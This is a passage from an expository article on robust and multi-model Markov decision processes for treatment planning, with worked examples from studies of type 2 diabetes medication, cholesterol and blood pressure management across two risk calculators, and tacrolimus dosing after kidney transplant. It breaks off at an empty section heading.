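Each $z$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the available margin that nature uses. With $\Gamma=0$, nature cannot change the estimated probabilities, so the result is the point-estimate policy. With $\Gamma=10$, one unit for each HbA1c range, the limit never binds and nature can use the full intervals. A transition with an estimated probability of zero stays at zero by definition, as in the liver model.

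The row for men with an HbA1c of 6% to 6.5% is short enough to work by hand. It is based on 52 men. After three months 13.5% of them were below 6%, 50% were in the same range and 36.5% were between 6.5% and 7%. Nature can lower the first of these by 13.5 percentage points and the other two by 15.4 points, and can raise any of them by 18.9 points. Suppose that, from the next period on, the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 8 QALYs. (These values are invented and much further apart than the real ones.) The expected value under the point estimate is

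$$0.135\times10+0.500\times9+0.365\times8=8.77.$$

With the full intervals, nature raises the probability of the worst outcome by 18.9 points, to 55.5%. It takes those points first from the best outcome, whose probability falls to zero, and then takes the remaining 5.5 from the middle one. This uses all of two margins and 36% of a third margin, so it needs a budget of 2.36.

A budget of 1 limits the share of patients that nature can move from the best outcome to the worst. Moving a share $x$ counts against the budget twice, once for the outcome they leave and once for the outcome they join. The total is $x/0.135+x/0.189$, which reaches 1 when $x$ is 7.9 percentage points.

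| Budget Γ | Below 6% | 6% to 6.5% | 6.5% to 7% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 50.0% | 36.5% | 8.77 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 8.61 |
| 2 | 0% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 8.48 |
| 2.36 or more | 0% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 8.45 |

The first unit of budget accounts for about half of the possible damage because it goes to the most harmful change available. Zhang and colleagues showed that this worst-case calculation is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Speed matters because the robust recursion repeats the calculation for every state, action and period.

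### How much robustness recovers

The results count QALYs from birth, with each year before diagnosis counting in full, so the differences look small. For men, the point-estimate policy gives 62.53 QALYs if the estimates are right and 61.70 in the worst case over the full intervals. For women, the figures are 65.74 and 64.47. Only about nine and a half of the 62.53 QALYs for men, and nearly eleven of the 65.74 for women, come after diagnosis. The worst case removes about 9% of these post-diagnosis QALYs for men and 12% for women.

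If HbA1c rises faster than expected, patients have more complications under any treatment plan, so most of these losses would occur whatever the policy. Relying on point estimates causes only the part of the loss that a different policy would have avoided. This makes it misleading to compare the whole loss, as Zhang and colleagues do, with the estimated 0.04 QALYs per patient gained from using aspirin to prevent heart attacks in 45-year-old men.

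That part is much smaller. In the published plots, the fully robust policy yields about 61.9 QALYs for men and between 64.9 and 65.0 for women in the worst case. It therefore recovers about 0.2 of the 0.82 QALYs that men lose in the worst case (about a quarter) and 0.4 to 0.5 of the 1.27 that women lose (between a third and two-fifths). If the point estimates are right, the policy loses men 0.09 QALYs and women 0.11, or 33 and 40 days of healthy life.

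A smaller budget gives a better trade-off. With $\Gamma=2$, the policy's worst case is 61.82 QALYs for men and 64.87 for women, which achieves over half of the full improvement for men and most of it for women. Under the point estimates, the policy loses only 0.01 QALYs for men and 0.04 for women. The confidence level matters less than the budget, and Zhang and colleagues found that the results were only moderately sensitive to confidence levels between 80% and 99%.

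All these differences are small compared with the estimated benefit of optimising treatment at all. In the dissertation, Zhang estimated that a point-estimate policy gave men 0.54 and women 0.84 more QALYs than following the American Diabetes Association's treatment goal. Zhang used the same model to compute and evaluate this policy, so the gain is probably exaggerated. Even so, it suggests that whether to use a computed policy instead of the guideline may matter more than which computed policy to use.

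### A thousand sampled matrices

To test the policies under errors less extreme than the worst case, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 transition matrices from a distribution around the estimates. They used each matrix for the patient's whole life and calculated the QALYs under every policy.

The worst of the 1,000 results were far better than the theoretical worst case. The standard deviation of the results was 0.05 to 0.06 QALYs for men and 0.09 to 0.10 for women, depending on the policy, so the point-estimate policy's theoretical worst case is more than 12 standard deviations below its expected result. The point-estimate policy had the highest average, although its results varied slightly more than those of the robust policies. Zhang and colleagues concluded that protecting against the theoretical worst case may be too conservative for some decision makers.

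The earlier version in the dissertation gives exact figures. Zhang used a different formula for the confidence limits and sampled 10,000 matrices for each sex from across the uncertainty set.

| QALYs from birth to first event | Point-estimate policy | Robust policy, Γ = 2 | Fully robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, theoretical worst case | 61.73 | 61.82 | 61.92 |
| Men, worst of 10,000 samples | 62.30 | 62.30 | 62.21 |
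| Men, average of samples | 62.52 | 62.51 | 62.43 |
| Women, theoretical worst case | 64.51 | 64.86 | 64.91 |
| Women, worst of 10,000 samples | 65.37 | 65.36 | 65.30 |
| Women, average of samples | 65.71 | 65.68 | 65.59 |

The fully robust policy is the best of the three in the theoretical worst case but the worst in every other row. Even its least favourable sampled result is lower than the point-estimate policy's. The extra caution would help only a patient far unluckier than anyone in the 10,000 samples. Zhang concluded that the robust policies could help the patients with the worst HbA1c transitions, but the point-estimate policy was better for the general population.

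For men, the fully robust policy gains 0.19 QALYs in the worst case and loses 0.10 on average. By a rough calculation, it is worth choosing only if the worst case has a probability of at least about a third, assuming the average result holds otherwise. For women, the threshold is just under a quarter. For the policy with $\Gamma=2$, it is about 12% for men and 9% for women. Even these lower probabilities are very high for an event that never came close to happening in the samples.

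The gap has two possible causes. The theoretical worst case allows the matrix to change every three months, whereas each sampled matrix stays fixed. The worst case also combines the worst permitted values in all ten rows. Zhang's results indicate that the second cause matters much more. In the dissertation, holding one bad matrix fixed throughout changed the worst-case values of the robust policies by less than 0.01 QALYs. The corresponding bounds in the later paper are much looser and don't settle the question. But random sampling almost never produces ten bad rows together. If each row independently has a one in ten chance of being among its own worst tenth, the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion.

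### Why caution leads to insulin

The fully robust policy treats more aggressively. It adds a sulfonylurea sooner and moves patients to insulin much earlier, while the point-estimate policy relies more on metformin. Zhang and colleagues note that diabetes specialists debate both strategies, so neither is unreasonable. They add that robust planning also led to earlier treatment in the liver model.

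As in the liver model, the reason is that only the less aggressive option is uncertain. Changes in HbA1c are uncertain for a patient on tablets, but the model assumes that insulin keeps HbA1c under control because the dose can be adjusted as needed. Starting insulin therefore removes most of the harm that the uncertainty could cause, so a plan made for the worst case starts it early.

Real patients on insulin need injections and regular blood sugar checks, often gain weight, and risk severe hypoglycaemia. An early switch imposes these burdens even on patients whose HbA1c would have stayed low on tablets for years. The model includes a deduction for taking insulin and a probability of severe hypoglycaemia, but both are point estimates. The robust policy therefore allows for a worst case in the disease but not in the harms of treatment.

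Zhang and colleagues describe how to account for uncertainty about event risks by using the highest plausible risk in every period, but their case study concentrates on the HbA1c matrix. Using the highest plausible risk of hypoglycaemia on insulin would make insulin less attractive, so the cautious advice might be to start it later. A policy that is robust to rising HbA1c may be the more dangerous one for patients who are much more likely than average to be harmed by a hypoglycaemic episode, such as frail people who live alone.

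The results also depend heavily on how the model counts hypoglycaemia. When Zhang treated it as a passing symptom instead of an event that ends the count, the fully robust policy's worst-case advantage fell from 0.19 to 0.008 QALYs for men (about three days) and from 0.40 to 0.004 for women (about a day and a half). This is probably because the point-estimate policy has less reason to delay insulin when an episode reduces QALYs so little, so the two policies differ less. Zhang compared the smaller gains with those from vaccines against pneumococcal disease, measles and rubella, which are the same size. But vaccine gains are averages over everyone vaccinated, whereas the robust policy gains only in the theoretical worst case and does worse on average.

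The choice between these two ways of counting matters more than the uncertainty about the transition matrix. It changes the expected total by about 2 QALYs for men and 2.8 for women, partly because the count continues after an episode. The planner would not have learned this from any uncertainty set around the transition probabilities.

### Sampling error is not patient heterogeneity

The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues' remedy does not address the differences between patients that motivated it. When they define the uncertainty set, they attribute the uncertainty to sample variation, so their confidence limits cover only sampling error.

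In the row for the 52 men, the chance of moving up a range is 36.5%, with limits of 21% and 55%. With 5,200 men and the same proportions, the limits would be about ten times closer together, at roughly 35% and 38%. With the health plan's full data they might be closer still, and the robust policy would become almost identical to the point-estimate policy, even though the patients would differ from one another as much as before.

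According to the dissertation, Zhang deliberately chose a small sample to study how the policy changes with the uncertainty budget. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but it means that the width of the intervals, and so the whole worst-case loss of 0.82 or 1.27 QALYs, depends on how many patients the researchers decided to include.

Even a wide interval may not cover the patients a doctor should worry about. Suppose half of the men in the row are stable, with a 10% chance of moving up, and half are progressing quickly, with a 63% chance. The average is 36.5%, as observed, but both chances fall outside the interval of 21% to 55%, which is wide because it is based on only 52 men. The planner would protect against a moderate error in the average without considering the actual chance for any of these patients.

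This also limits what we can conclude from the sampled matrices. In the dissertation, Zhang sampled each row separately, which suits sampling error because chance errors in one row are independent of those in another. But a patient who takes tablets irregularly, or whose pancreas is failing quickly, will tend to do badly at every level of HbA1c. If one patient in ten has such a trait, then one in ten has a bad probability in all ten rows, whereas sampling the rows separately would make that one in ten billion. The samples are therefore good evidence that the full intervals are too conservative for sampling error, but very little evidence about whether the point-estimate policy is safe for patients who progress unusually fast.

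The set omits other differences. Patients with 15 test results in five years may be sicker than average, or more conscientious, and this could bias every row in the same direction. The effect of each drug also varies between patients. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), a study of prostate cancer treatment, distinguishes more carefully between statistical error from a small cohort and later shifts in the patient population or the disease.

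### Less pessimistic uncertainty sets

Researchers have proposed several ways to make robust planning less conservative. One is the uncertainty budget, but it limits only how far the probabilities within each row can deviate from their estimates. All ten rows can still be bad at once, which is the main reason the theoretical worst case is so much worse than the samples.

A model nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice" addresses this by limiting the number of states whose probabilities can depart from the estimates. In the diabetes model, the planner might allow any three of the ten rows to differ from their estimates. This limit suits sampling error, since large errors in several independent rows are unlikely to occur together, but it suits fast progressors badly because they depart from the average in every row. The limit also makes the rows depend on one another, so the simple robust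 recursion doesn't apply. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, covers this model among several alternatives to the standard rectangular sets.

Another option is to stop requiring protection against every possibility in the set. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) describes chance-constrained planning as a response to how restrictive robust models are. The planner treats the parameters as random and looks for a policy that reaches a given level of performance with high probability, such as 95%. The diabetes samples allow a rough comparison. If the results are approximately normal, the level that a policy exceeds 95% of the time is 1.645 standard deviations below its average. For men, the policies' standard deviations differ by at most about 0.01 QALYs, so the fully robust policy's smaller spread could raise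 that level by less than 0.02 QALYs, while its lower average would reduce it by about 0.09. A planner who wanted 95% protection against sampling error would therefore still prefer the point-estimate policy.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, keep the worst-case objective but add a second test to choose among policies that tie on it. They argue that treating the environment as an adversary is too conservative in many settings, such as a drone flying in uncertain wind, which does not change in response to the drone's policy. A disease is not an adversary either. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and neither action leads to the good state, so ordinary robust planning ranks them equally, even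 though the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$.

A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. Abate and colleagues proved that a policy can always be both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and that finding one takes only slightly more computation than ordinary robust planning. Doctors lose nothing by using this criterion, but it would probably help little in the diabetes case. The fully robust policy gave up average performance to improve the worst case, and a rule for breaking ties among policies with the same worst case cannot reverse that. Such a rule would never select the policy with $\Gamma=2$, whose worst case is slightly lower but whose average is much better.

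Planners can also change the shape of the set. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes learning a set from data so that it is tight in the directions that affect the decision. In diabetes, a planner would then guard less against errors that don't change the choice of drug. However, the method is for robust optimisation in general and does not address sequences of treatments. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, proved that one standard algorithm is efficient for certain simple sets, including those that limit the largest error within a row, which makes robust policies faster to compute but does not make them less cautious.

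With the interval sets that Zhang and colleagues used, the best robust policy gives one treatment in each state, but with more general sets it may need to randomize between treatments. Grand-Clément observes that this may be hard to explain to practitioners, who would have to base part of the decision on a random number generator.

The approach that comes closest to patient heterogeneity links the rows through a few shared factors. Grand-Clément (2021), in *Robust and Interpretable Sequential Decision-Making for Healthcare*, developed a set of this kind and described it as significantly less pessimistic than earlier models, while still allowing efficient computation. Every row is a blend of $k$ basic patterns,

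$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s'),$$

where the weights $u_i$ are known and the patterns $w_i$ are uncertain. One pattern might represent stable disease and another rapid worsening. If the second is worse than estimated, every row that includes it gets worse in proportion to its weight. Nature can no longer choose ten separate misfortunes, but the set can still contain a patient who does badly at every level of HbA1c. Grand-Clément also applied robust planning to the decision to move hospital patients to intensive care before they deteriorate. Like Zhang, he compared policies under randomly sampled matrices as well as worst-case ones.

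A factor set would address patient heterogeneity only if the planner based its size on how much patients differ, not on the number of patients. Measuring how much they differ requires several transitions from each patient. Suppose that every patient has a 30% chance of a rise in HbA1c at each of 14 successive tests. The number of rises per patient would average 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If instead half the patients had a 10% chance and half a 50% chance, the average would still be 4.2, but the standard deviation would be 3.2. With only one transition per patient, the two populations would look the same. Zhang and colleagues required 15 test results from every patient, which could have been used to distinguish them.

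## Blood pressure and cholesterol: planning across several risk models

Drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure lower the risk of heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes, but they have side effects, and patients may take them for decades. In 2014, Mason and colleagues published an MDP for managing cholesterol and blood pressure together. In a 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, Steimle adapted this model to study what a planner should do when published estimates of a patient's risk differ.

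Each year from age 54 to 74, the doctor can start any of six drugs: a statin or a fibrate for cholesterol, and four classes of drug for blood pressure. A patient who starts a drug stays on it. The state has the same 4,096 combinations of readings and current drugs as the diabetes model that Steimle and Denton describe. Each drug improves the readings by a fixed proportion and slightly lowers quality of life in every year the patient takes it. QALYs accrue until the first stroke or heart disease event, or until death.

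### Two calculators, two answers

Modellers use a risk calculator, a set of equations fitted to long-term studies, to convert blood pressure and cholesterol readings into a yearly risk of heart attack or stroke. Two of the best-known calculators come from the Framingham Heart Study and the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association (ACC/AHA). They give different risks for the same patient, and Steimle reports from earlier work with Denton that the best treatment plan depends on which calculator the modeller uses.

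The estimated benefit of treatment differs widely between the two calculators. The best plan gives a man 1.88 more QALYs than no drugs if the Framingham calculator is right, but 0.70 more if the ACC/AHA calculator is right. For a woman, the figures are 1.67 and 0.21, an eightfold difference. A confidence interval around either calculator's estimates would reflect the limited number of people in its data, but not the differences between the studies.

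### One policy for several models

Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, proposed keeping all the credible models and looking for one policy that does well across them. Each model $m$ has its own transition probabilities $P^m$ and rewards $r^m$, and the planner gives it a weight $\lambda_m$, with the weights adding up to one. The policy must be the same in every model, because the doctor doesn't know which is right. The planner solves

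$$\max_\pi\;\sum_m\lambda_m\,v^m(\pi),\qquad v^m(\pi)=E_{\pi,P^m}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^m_t(s_t,a_t)+r^m_{T+1}(s_{T+1})\Big].$$

Here $v^m(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is true. The planner averages these expected rewards across models, whereas pooling the models averages their probabilities before computing a reward.

In the two-group example at the start, the pooled model's estimate for waiting was only 10 periods, so the resulting policy was to treat everyone when treatment was worth 12. A planner with a separate model for each group, weighted equally, would average the two values of waiting, 50 and 5.6 periods, and get the correct value of 27.8.

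The weights in that example are the shares of two kinds of patient, while in the calculator problem they express how much the planner trusts each calculator. The objective is the same in both cases, so it can represent differences between patients as well as doubt about the evidence, provided the set of models includes one for each kind of patient. Each model is a complete set of probabilities, so one can describe a patient who does badly in every state. The uncertainty budget in the glucose model could not single out such a patient.

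### When averaging the probabilities goes wrong

A small example from Steimle's dissertation, retold here with an invented medical story but her numbers, shows how averaging can fail when there are two decisions. A patient first gets treatment X or Y, which may make them well enough for a second drug, P or Q. A cure is worth 1 and any other outcome 0.

Under model 1, which has a weight of 0.8, X and Y each get 10% of patients to the second stage, where Q cures everyone and P cures nobody. Under model 2, which has a weight of 0.2, X gets 90% of patients and Y gets 10% to the second stage, where P cures everyone and Q cures nobody.

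| Policy | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then P | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| X, then Q | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Y, then P | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Y, then Q | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

Solving the models separately produces conflicting choices for the second drug. Following the more credible model means using Q, for a weighted value of 0.08. Averaging the transition matrices also leads to Q. In the averaged model, 26% of patients given X reach the second stage and Q cures 80% of them, so X followed by Q appears to have a value of 0.208. Its actual weighted value is 0.08, less than half the 0.18 for X followed by P.

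The averaged model does not account for what the planner learns when a patient reaches the second stage. After treatment X, a patient is nine times as likely to reach that stage under model 2 as under model 1. By Bayes' rule, reaching it raises the probability of model 2 from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, so P is the better drug for that patient.

### Finding the policy

Backward induction also fails in this example. It requires choosing the second drug before the first, but the right weights at the second stage depend on the first treatment. Steimle showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can solve every large case in reasonable time. Denton (2023) notes that worst-case planning without rectangularity is also NP-hard.

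A doctor could in principle use the patient's whole history to work out which model is right. Steimle calls this the adaptive problem, and it is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. One random test problem with only two states, two actions, two models and five decisions took more than 19 minutes to solve. In these small tests, using the history improved the result by less than 0.1% on average and never by as much as 2%. But five decisions leave little time to learn which model is right, so the tests are weak evidence about patients whose response becomes clear over years of treatment.

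Steimle concentrates on policies that use only the current state, because doctors can follow them as ordinary guidelines. She proved that the best such policy never needs to choose treatments at random. There are several ways to look for it:

- **Integer programming** represents the choice of each action in each state and period as a yes-or-no variable. It finds the best policy but is practical only for small problems.
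- **Branch-and-bound** first lets every model have its own policy, then requires the policies to agree in one state and period after another, discarding combinations that cannot beat the best policy found so far. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, found a custom version much faster than integer programming. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes*, developed one for problems with no final period.
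- **Weight-Select-Update** is a fast approximation. It works backwards and keeps a separate value for each model. In every state it selects the action with the highest weighted value, then updates each model's value for that action.

Weight-Select-Update uses the original weights throughout, so in the example it chooses Q and gets 0.08. Such failures were rare in Steimle's random test problems, where the method fell short of the best policy by less than 0.01% on average and 1.0% at worst. Averaging the parameters first fell short by 3.5% on average and 51.9% at worst.

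*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) addresses the same problem with coordinate ascent, which improves one part of a solution at a time while holding the rest fixed. This can correct the weights, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy. In the example, a planner who starts from X and Q and holds X fixed would find that model 2 now has more weight at the second stage, and would switch to P. But if the planner starts from Y and Q, no single change helps, so the procedure could stop at 0.08.

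### What the combined policy gained

Steimle applied Weight-Select-Update to the cholesterol and blood pressure problem with equal weights on the two calculators. It took 11 seconds, compared with about 9 for each calculator alone. The table shows the QALYs gained per 1,000 patients, compared with never starting any drug. (For the men's Framingham policy, Steimle prints an average of 1,211, but her two results average 1,221.)

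| Patients and policy | If ACC/AHA is right | If Framingham is right | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, ACC/AHA policy | 696 | 1,789 | 1,242 |
| Men, Framingham policy | 562 | 1,881 | 1,221 |
| Men, combined policy | 679 | 1,841 | 1,260 |
| Women, ACC/AHA policy | 205 | 1,401 | 803 |
| Women, Framingham policy | −155 | 1,670 | 758 |
| Women, combined policy | 148 | 1,464 | 806 |

For men, the combined policy is a good compromise. If the ACC/AHA calculator is right, the policy's regret is 17 QALYs per 1,000 men, compared with 134 for relying on Framingham. If Framingham is right, its regret is 39, compared with 92 for relying on ACC/AHA.

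The results for women are less reassuring. The combined policy still has a regret of 206 if Framingham is right. On the equal-weight average, it beats the ACC/AHA policy by only 3 QALYs per 1,000 women, or about one day of healthy life each, compared with about a week for men. Women benefit mainly from avoiding the Framingham policy, which leaves them worse off than no treatment if the ACC/AHA calculator is right. Steimle suggests this is probably because the policy gives many women side effects from drugs that barely reduce their risk.

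Both single-calculator policies give ACE inhibitors or ARBs, which are blood pressure drugs, to relatively few women. The combined policy uses them more for some women, so it is not simply a compromise between the other two. All three policies start men on statins immediately and rely heavily on statins for women, so they differ mostly in their use of fibrates and blood pressure drugs.

Here, averaging the parameters first did nearly as well as Weight-Select-Update, probably because the two versions of the model differ only in the risk of events. Patients' cholesterol and blood pressure change in the same way in both, so the state a patient reaches gives little evidence about which calculator is right. The example with drugs P and Q was designed so that the state would give strong evidence.

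Steimle also estimated the health gain from knowing which of the two calculators is correct, assuming that one of them is. The gain is at most 28 QALYs per 1,000 men and 132 per 1,000 women, or about 10 and 48 days of healthy life per person. For women, better data on cardiovascular risk could therefore help far more than a better way of combining the existing calculators.

### Weighted averages and worst cases

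A worst-case planner with the same two calculators would choose the Framingham policy for women. Under that policy, women do worse if Framingham is right than if ACC/AHA is right. But no other policy does better if Framingham is right, so no other policy has a better worst case. The Framingham policy could still leave women 155 QALYs per 1,000 worse off than no treatment would.

This happens because worst-case planning compares total health, so it prioritises the calculator with the more pessimistic forecast, even if the decision matters more under the other one. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem. Among the three policies for women, the combined policy has the smallest maximum regret, at 206, compared with 269 for the ACC/AHA policy and 361 for the Framingham policy.

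Averaging also fails to distinguish certain harm to a few patients from a small chance of harm to all of them. Suppose a drug adds 1 QALY under a model with a weight of 95% and takes away 10 under a model with a weight of 5%. The weighted average is a gain of 0.45 QALYs, so the planner recommends the drug. If the weights are shares of patients, 5% of patients will be badly harmed. If they reflect uncertainty about the evidence, there is a 5% chance that the drug will badly harm everyone. A health authority might accept one of these risks and not the other.

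Steimle compared the approaches in a second study, on when women should start or increase statins. This time she took the ACC/AHA risks as known and drew 30 versions of the cholesterol transition tables from a distribution around the estimates. She valued a QALY at $20,000 because uncertainty affected the decisions at that value.

Optimizing the weighted average over the 30 complete models led to the same policy as optimizing the worst case. Averaging the tables first produced almost the same policy. Only a robust policy with a rectangular uncertainty set, which could combine the worst rows from different models, started and increased statins more aggressively. The robust policies for liver disease and blood sugar similarly started treatment earlier.

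With the wider of two spreads of models, the rectangular policy's largest regret was 102 QALYs per 1,000 women, compared with 27.5 for the policy from the averaged tables. The averaged-table policy did better in all 30 models, by 1.4 to 87.5 QALYs per 1,000 women. Worst-case planning over complete models did not cause such losses, so the problem was combining rows from different models.

This is good evidence that a policy based on average parameters can work well when the plausible models are similar. It is weaker evidence about patients who differ, because Steimle, like Zhang, drew each row separately.

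### Where the weights come from

Steimle suggests that planners could take the weights from expert judgement or a probability distribution, set them equal, or vary them to see what changes. In her figures, this choice can change which policy is best. The equal-weight policy is the best of the three in the table when the weight on Framingham is between about 24% and 75% for men, but only between about 48% and 60% for women. A planner who gave Framingham a weight of 40% would therefore do better to use the plain ACC/AHA policy for women than the equal-weight one.

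The planner could instead compute a new policy for each weight, as Steimle did across the whole range. She proved that, with two models, raising a model's weight never makes the Weight-Select-Update policy perform worse in that model. Decision makers can therefore see how much they must give up under one calculator to gain under the other, without first agreeing on a weight. They still have to choose a policy, and their choice implies something about how much they trust each calculator.

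Records of heart attacks and strokes among similar patients could show which calculator predicts these events more accurately and should therefore get more weight. But if both calculators are wrong in the same direction, reweighting will only favour the less inaccurate one. Changing the weights also can't test assumptions that the models share, such as the effect of each drug on cholesterol and blood pressure.

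A planner can widen the set of models to cover more of these assumptions. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier version of their article, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2019) included several models of how the disease progresses without treatment, as well as the conflicting risk calculators. Li and Denton (2023) extended the method to diseases whose true state the doctor cannot observe directly. Both approaches require someone to write down the alternative models. When the doubt is about unrecorded reasons for past treatment, there may be no published alternatives, and researchers have instead generated many possible causal models.

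## Diabetes after transplantation: when records hide why patients were treated

People who receive a donated kidney have to take drugs that suppress the immune system so that it doesn't attack the new organ. One of these drugs, tacrolimus, can also raise blood glucose, and some patients develop diabetes for the first time in the months after the operation. Doctors call this new-onset diabetes after transplantation. Lowering the tacrolimus dose reduces the risk of diabetes but makes rejection more likely. If the doctor keeps the dose high to protect the kidney, the patient may need insulin to lower blood glucose.

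Saghafian (2023), in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, tried to learn better prescriptions from the records of kidney recipients at the Mayo Clinic, but doctors know more than they write down. A doctor may suspect early rejection because of how a patient looks, or because the patient admits to missing doses, and so keep the tacrolimus dose high. If the doctor doesn't record that suspicion, high doses may be associated with more rejections than low doses, even though they prevent some.

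### A precise estimate of the wrong effect

This is unmeasured confounding, and unlike sampling error, it does not shrink as the number of patients grows. The hypothetical drug that doctors gave mainly to frail patients cut deaths by 7.5 percentage points on average, but in the records it appeared to raise them by 9 points, from 16% to 25%. With 10,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be 7.9 to 10.1 points. With a million in each, it would narrow to 8.9 to 9.1 points but still be far from the true effect.

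Most methods for learning treatment regimes, including Q-learning, assume that once the analyst accounts for the recorded history, the doctor's choice carries no further information about how the patient would fare under each treatment. Statisticians call this assumption sequential ignorability. Analysts usually cannot test it with observational records, because the records lack the information that would reveal a violation.

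Repeated treatment makes the problem worse because the hidden factors change over time and respond to earlier treatment. A high dose of tacrolimus in the first month may impair a patient's glucose control before any test detects it, and the doctor may react to early symptoms in the second month. Because the hidden condition results from one treatment decision and influences the next, the analyst cannot treat it as a fixed trait.

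### The Mayo Clinic records

The data cover 407 patients who had a kidney transplant during a seven-year period and came for follow-up 1, 4 and 12 months later. Saghafian filled in missing values and used cubic splines to create monthly records for the whole year. With 13 items per patient per month, including glucose and tacrolimus tests, blood pressure and cholesterol, this gives 63,492 data points. But four items, such as sex and race, do not change during the year, so the three visits supplied at most about 12,600 separate values. The splines and the other imputed values account for the rest.

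Each month the doctor chooses a low or high dose of tacrolimus, with or without insulin, so there are four possible actions. The patient's actual condition combines a low, medium or high concentration of tacrolimus in the body with diabetes, prediabetes or normal glucose, giving nine possibilities. This condition is hidden because the blood tests for drug concentration and glucose are prone to error.

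Each year in a given condition has a quality-of-life score, from 0.68 for diabetes with low tacrolimus to 0.95 for normal glucose with high tacrolimus. Within each glucose category, the score is higher with more tacrolimus because the risk of rejection is lower. The score depends only on the patient's condition, so it doesn't directly penalize insulin injections, unlike the score in the model of type 2 diabetes drugs.

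### From one causal model to a set

A causal model, in this case, is a complete account of how the hidden condition changes under each combination of drugs and how likely each test result is in each condition. With a single causal model, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the doctor acts on a belief (a probability for each hidden condition) instead of a known state. If $b(i)$ is the present probability of condition $i$, then after action $a$ and test result $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of condition $j$:

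$$b'(j)=\frac{q(o\mid j,a)\sum_i b(i)\,p(j\mid i,a)}{\sum_k q(o\mid k,a)\sum_i b(i)\,p(k\mid i,a)}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of moving between conditions and $q$ is the chance of the test result. Both are uncertain, which affects how to interpret a test result. Suppose a glucose test is positive for 90% of people with diabetes and 10% of those without. If one model estimates a 20% chance of diabetes after a month on a high dose, a positive result raises it to 69%. If another model estimates 40%, the same result raises it to 86%.

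Saghafian calls a regime that the planner judges under a set of causal models an "ambiguous dynamic treatment regime". The case study builds and uses this set as follows.

1. Estimate the transition and test probabilities with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between inferring the hidden conditions from the tests and re-estimating the probabilities from those inferences.
2. Take other models within a fixed relative-entropy distance of this estimate, the same measure of distance that Kaufman and colleagues used for the liver model. The case study has four models in all.
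3. For every patient and every model, start with equal probabilities for the nine conditions and update the belief month by month.
4. Estimate the value $v^m(\pi)$ of each candidate regime $\pi$ under each model $m$.
5. Combine the highest and lowest of these values, and choose the regime with the best combination.

The fifth step uses a pessimism parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$U_\alpha(\pi)=\alpha\,\min_m v^m(\pi)+(1-\alpha)\,\max_m v^m(\pi).$$

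With $\alpha=1$ this is worst-case planning, and with $\alpha=0$ the planner assumes the most favourable model. Suppose one regime is worth between 0.70 and 0.90 depending on the model, and another between 0.78 and 0.82. The planner will choose the second if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and the first if it is below 0.5. The choice depends only on each regime's lowest and highest values, and the planner doesn't need to estimate how probable each model is. In the blood pressure study, by contrast, Steimle gave every model a weight.

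### Two ways to learn a regime

Nobody has tried the candidate regimes on these patients, so both learning methods reweight what happened under the doctors' own choices. Under a given model, the value of a regime satisfies

$$V^m(b_t)=E\left[\frac{\pi(a_t\mid b_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid b_t)}\Big(g_t+\gamma V^m(b_{t+1})\Big)\;\middle|\;b_t\right],$$

where $g_t$ is the month's quality-of-life score, $\gamma$ is 0.95 per month, and $\mu$ is the probability that doctors chose the recorded action. If doctors chose a combination of drugs 20% of the time and the regime would choose it 60% of the time, that month counts three times. Saghafian estimated $\mu$ by logistic regression and tuned the regression so that every action had a probability of at least 5%. No single month can therefore count more than 20 times.

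The computer represents the value function as a weighted sum of 13 fixed functions of the belief. It looks for the coefficients that bring the two sides of the equation as close as possible on average over the records, with a penalty for large coefficients.

Direct Augmented V-Learning does this separately for each causal model, then combines the lowest and highest resulting values using $\alpha$. Safe Augmented V-Learning combines the models earlier, by mixing the coefficient vectors with the smallest and largest norms in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. It then computes one value function from the mixture.

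In the safe method, $\alpha$ does not reliably represent pessimism. With a single coefficient, −3 has a larger magnitude than 2 but gives a lower value, so the smallest coefficients need not belong to the worst model. In Saghafian's experiment with simulated data, the safe method's estimated gain was 1.442 at $\alpha=0$ and 1.444 at $\alpha=1$. The results vary less with $\alpha$ than the direct method's, but this may be because $\alpha$ has little to do with the worst case in the safe method.

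### What the theory guarantees

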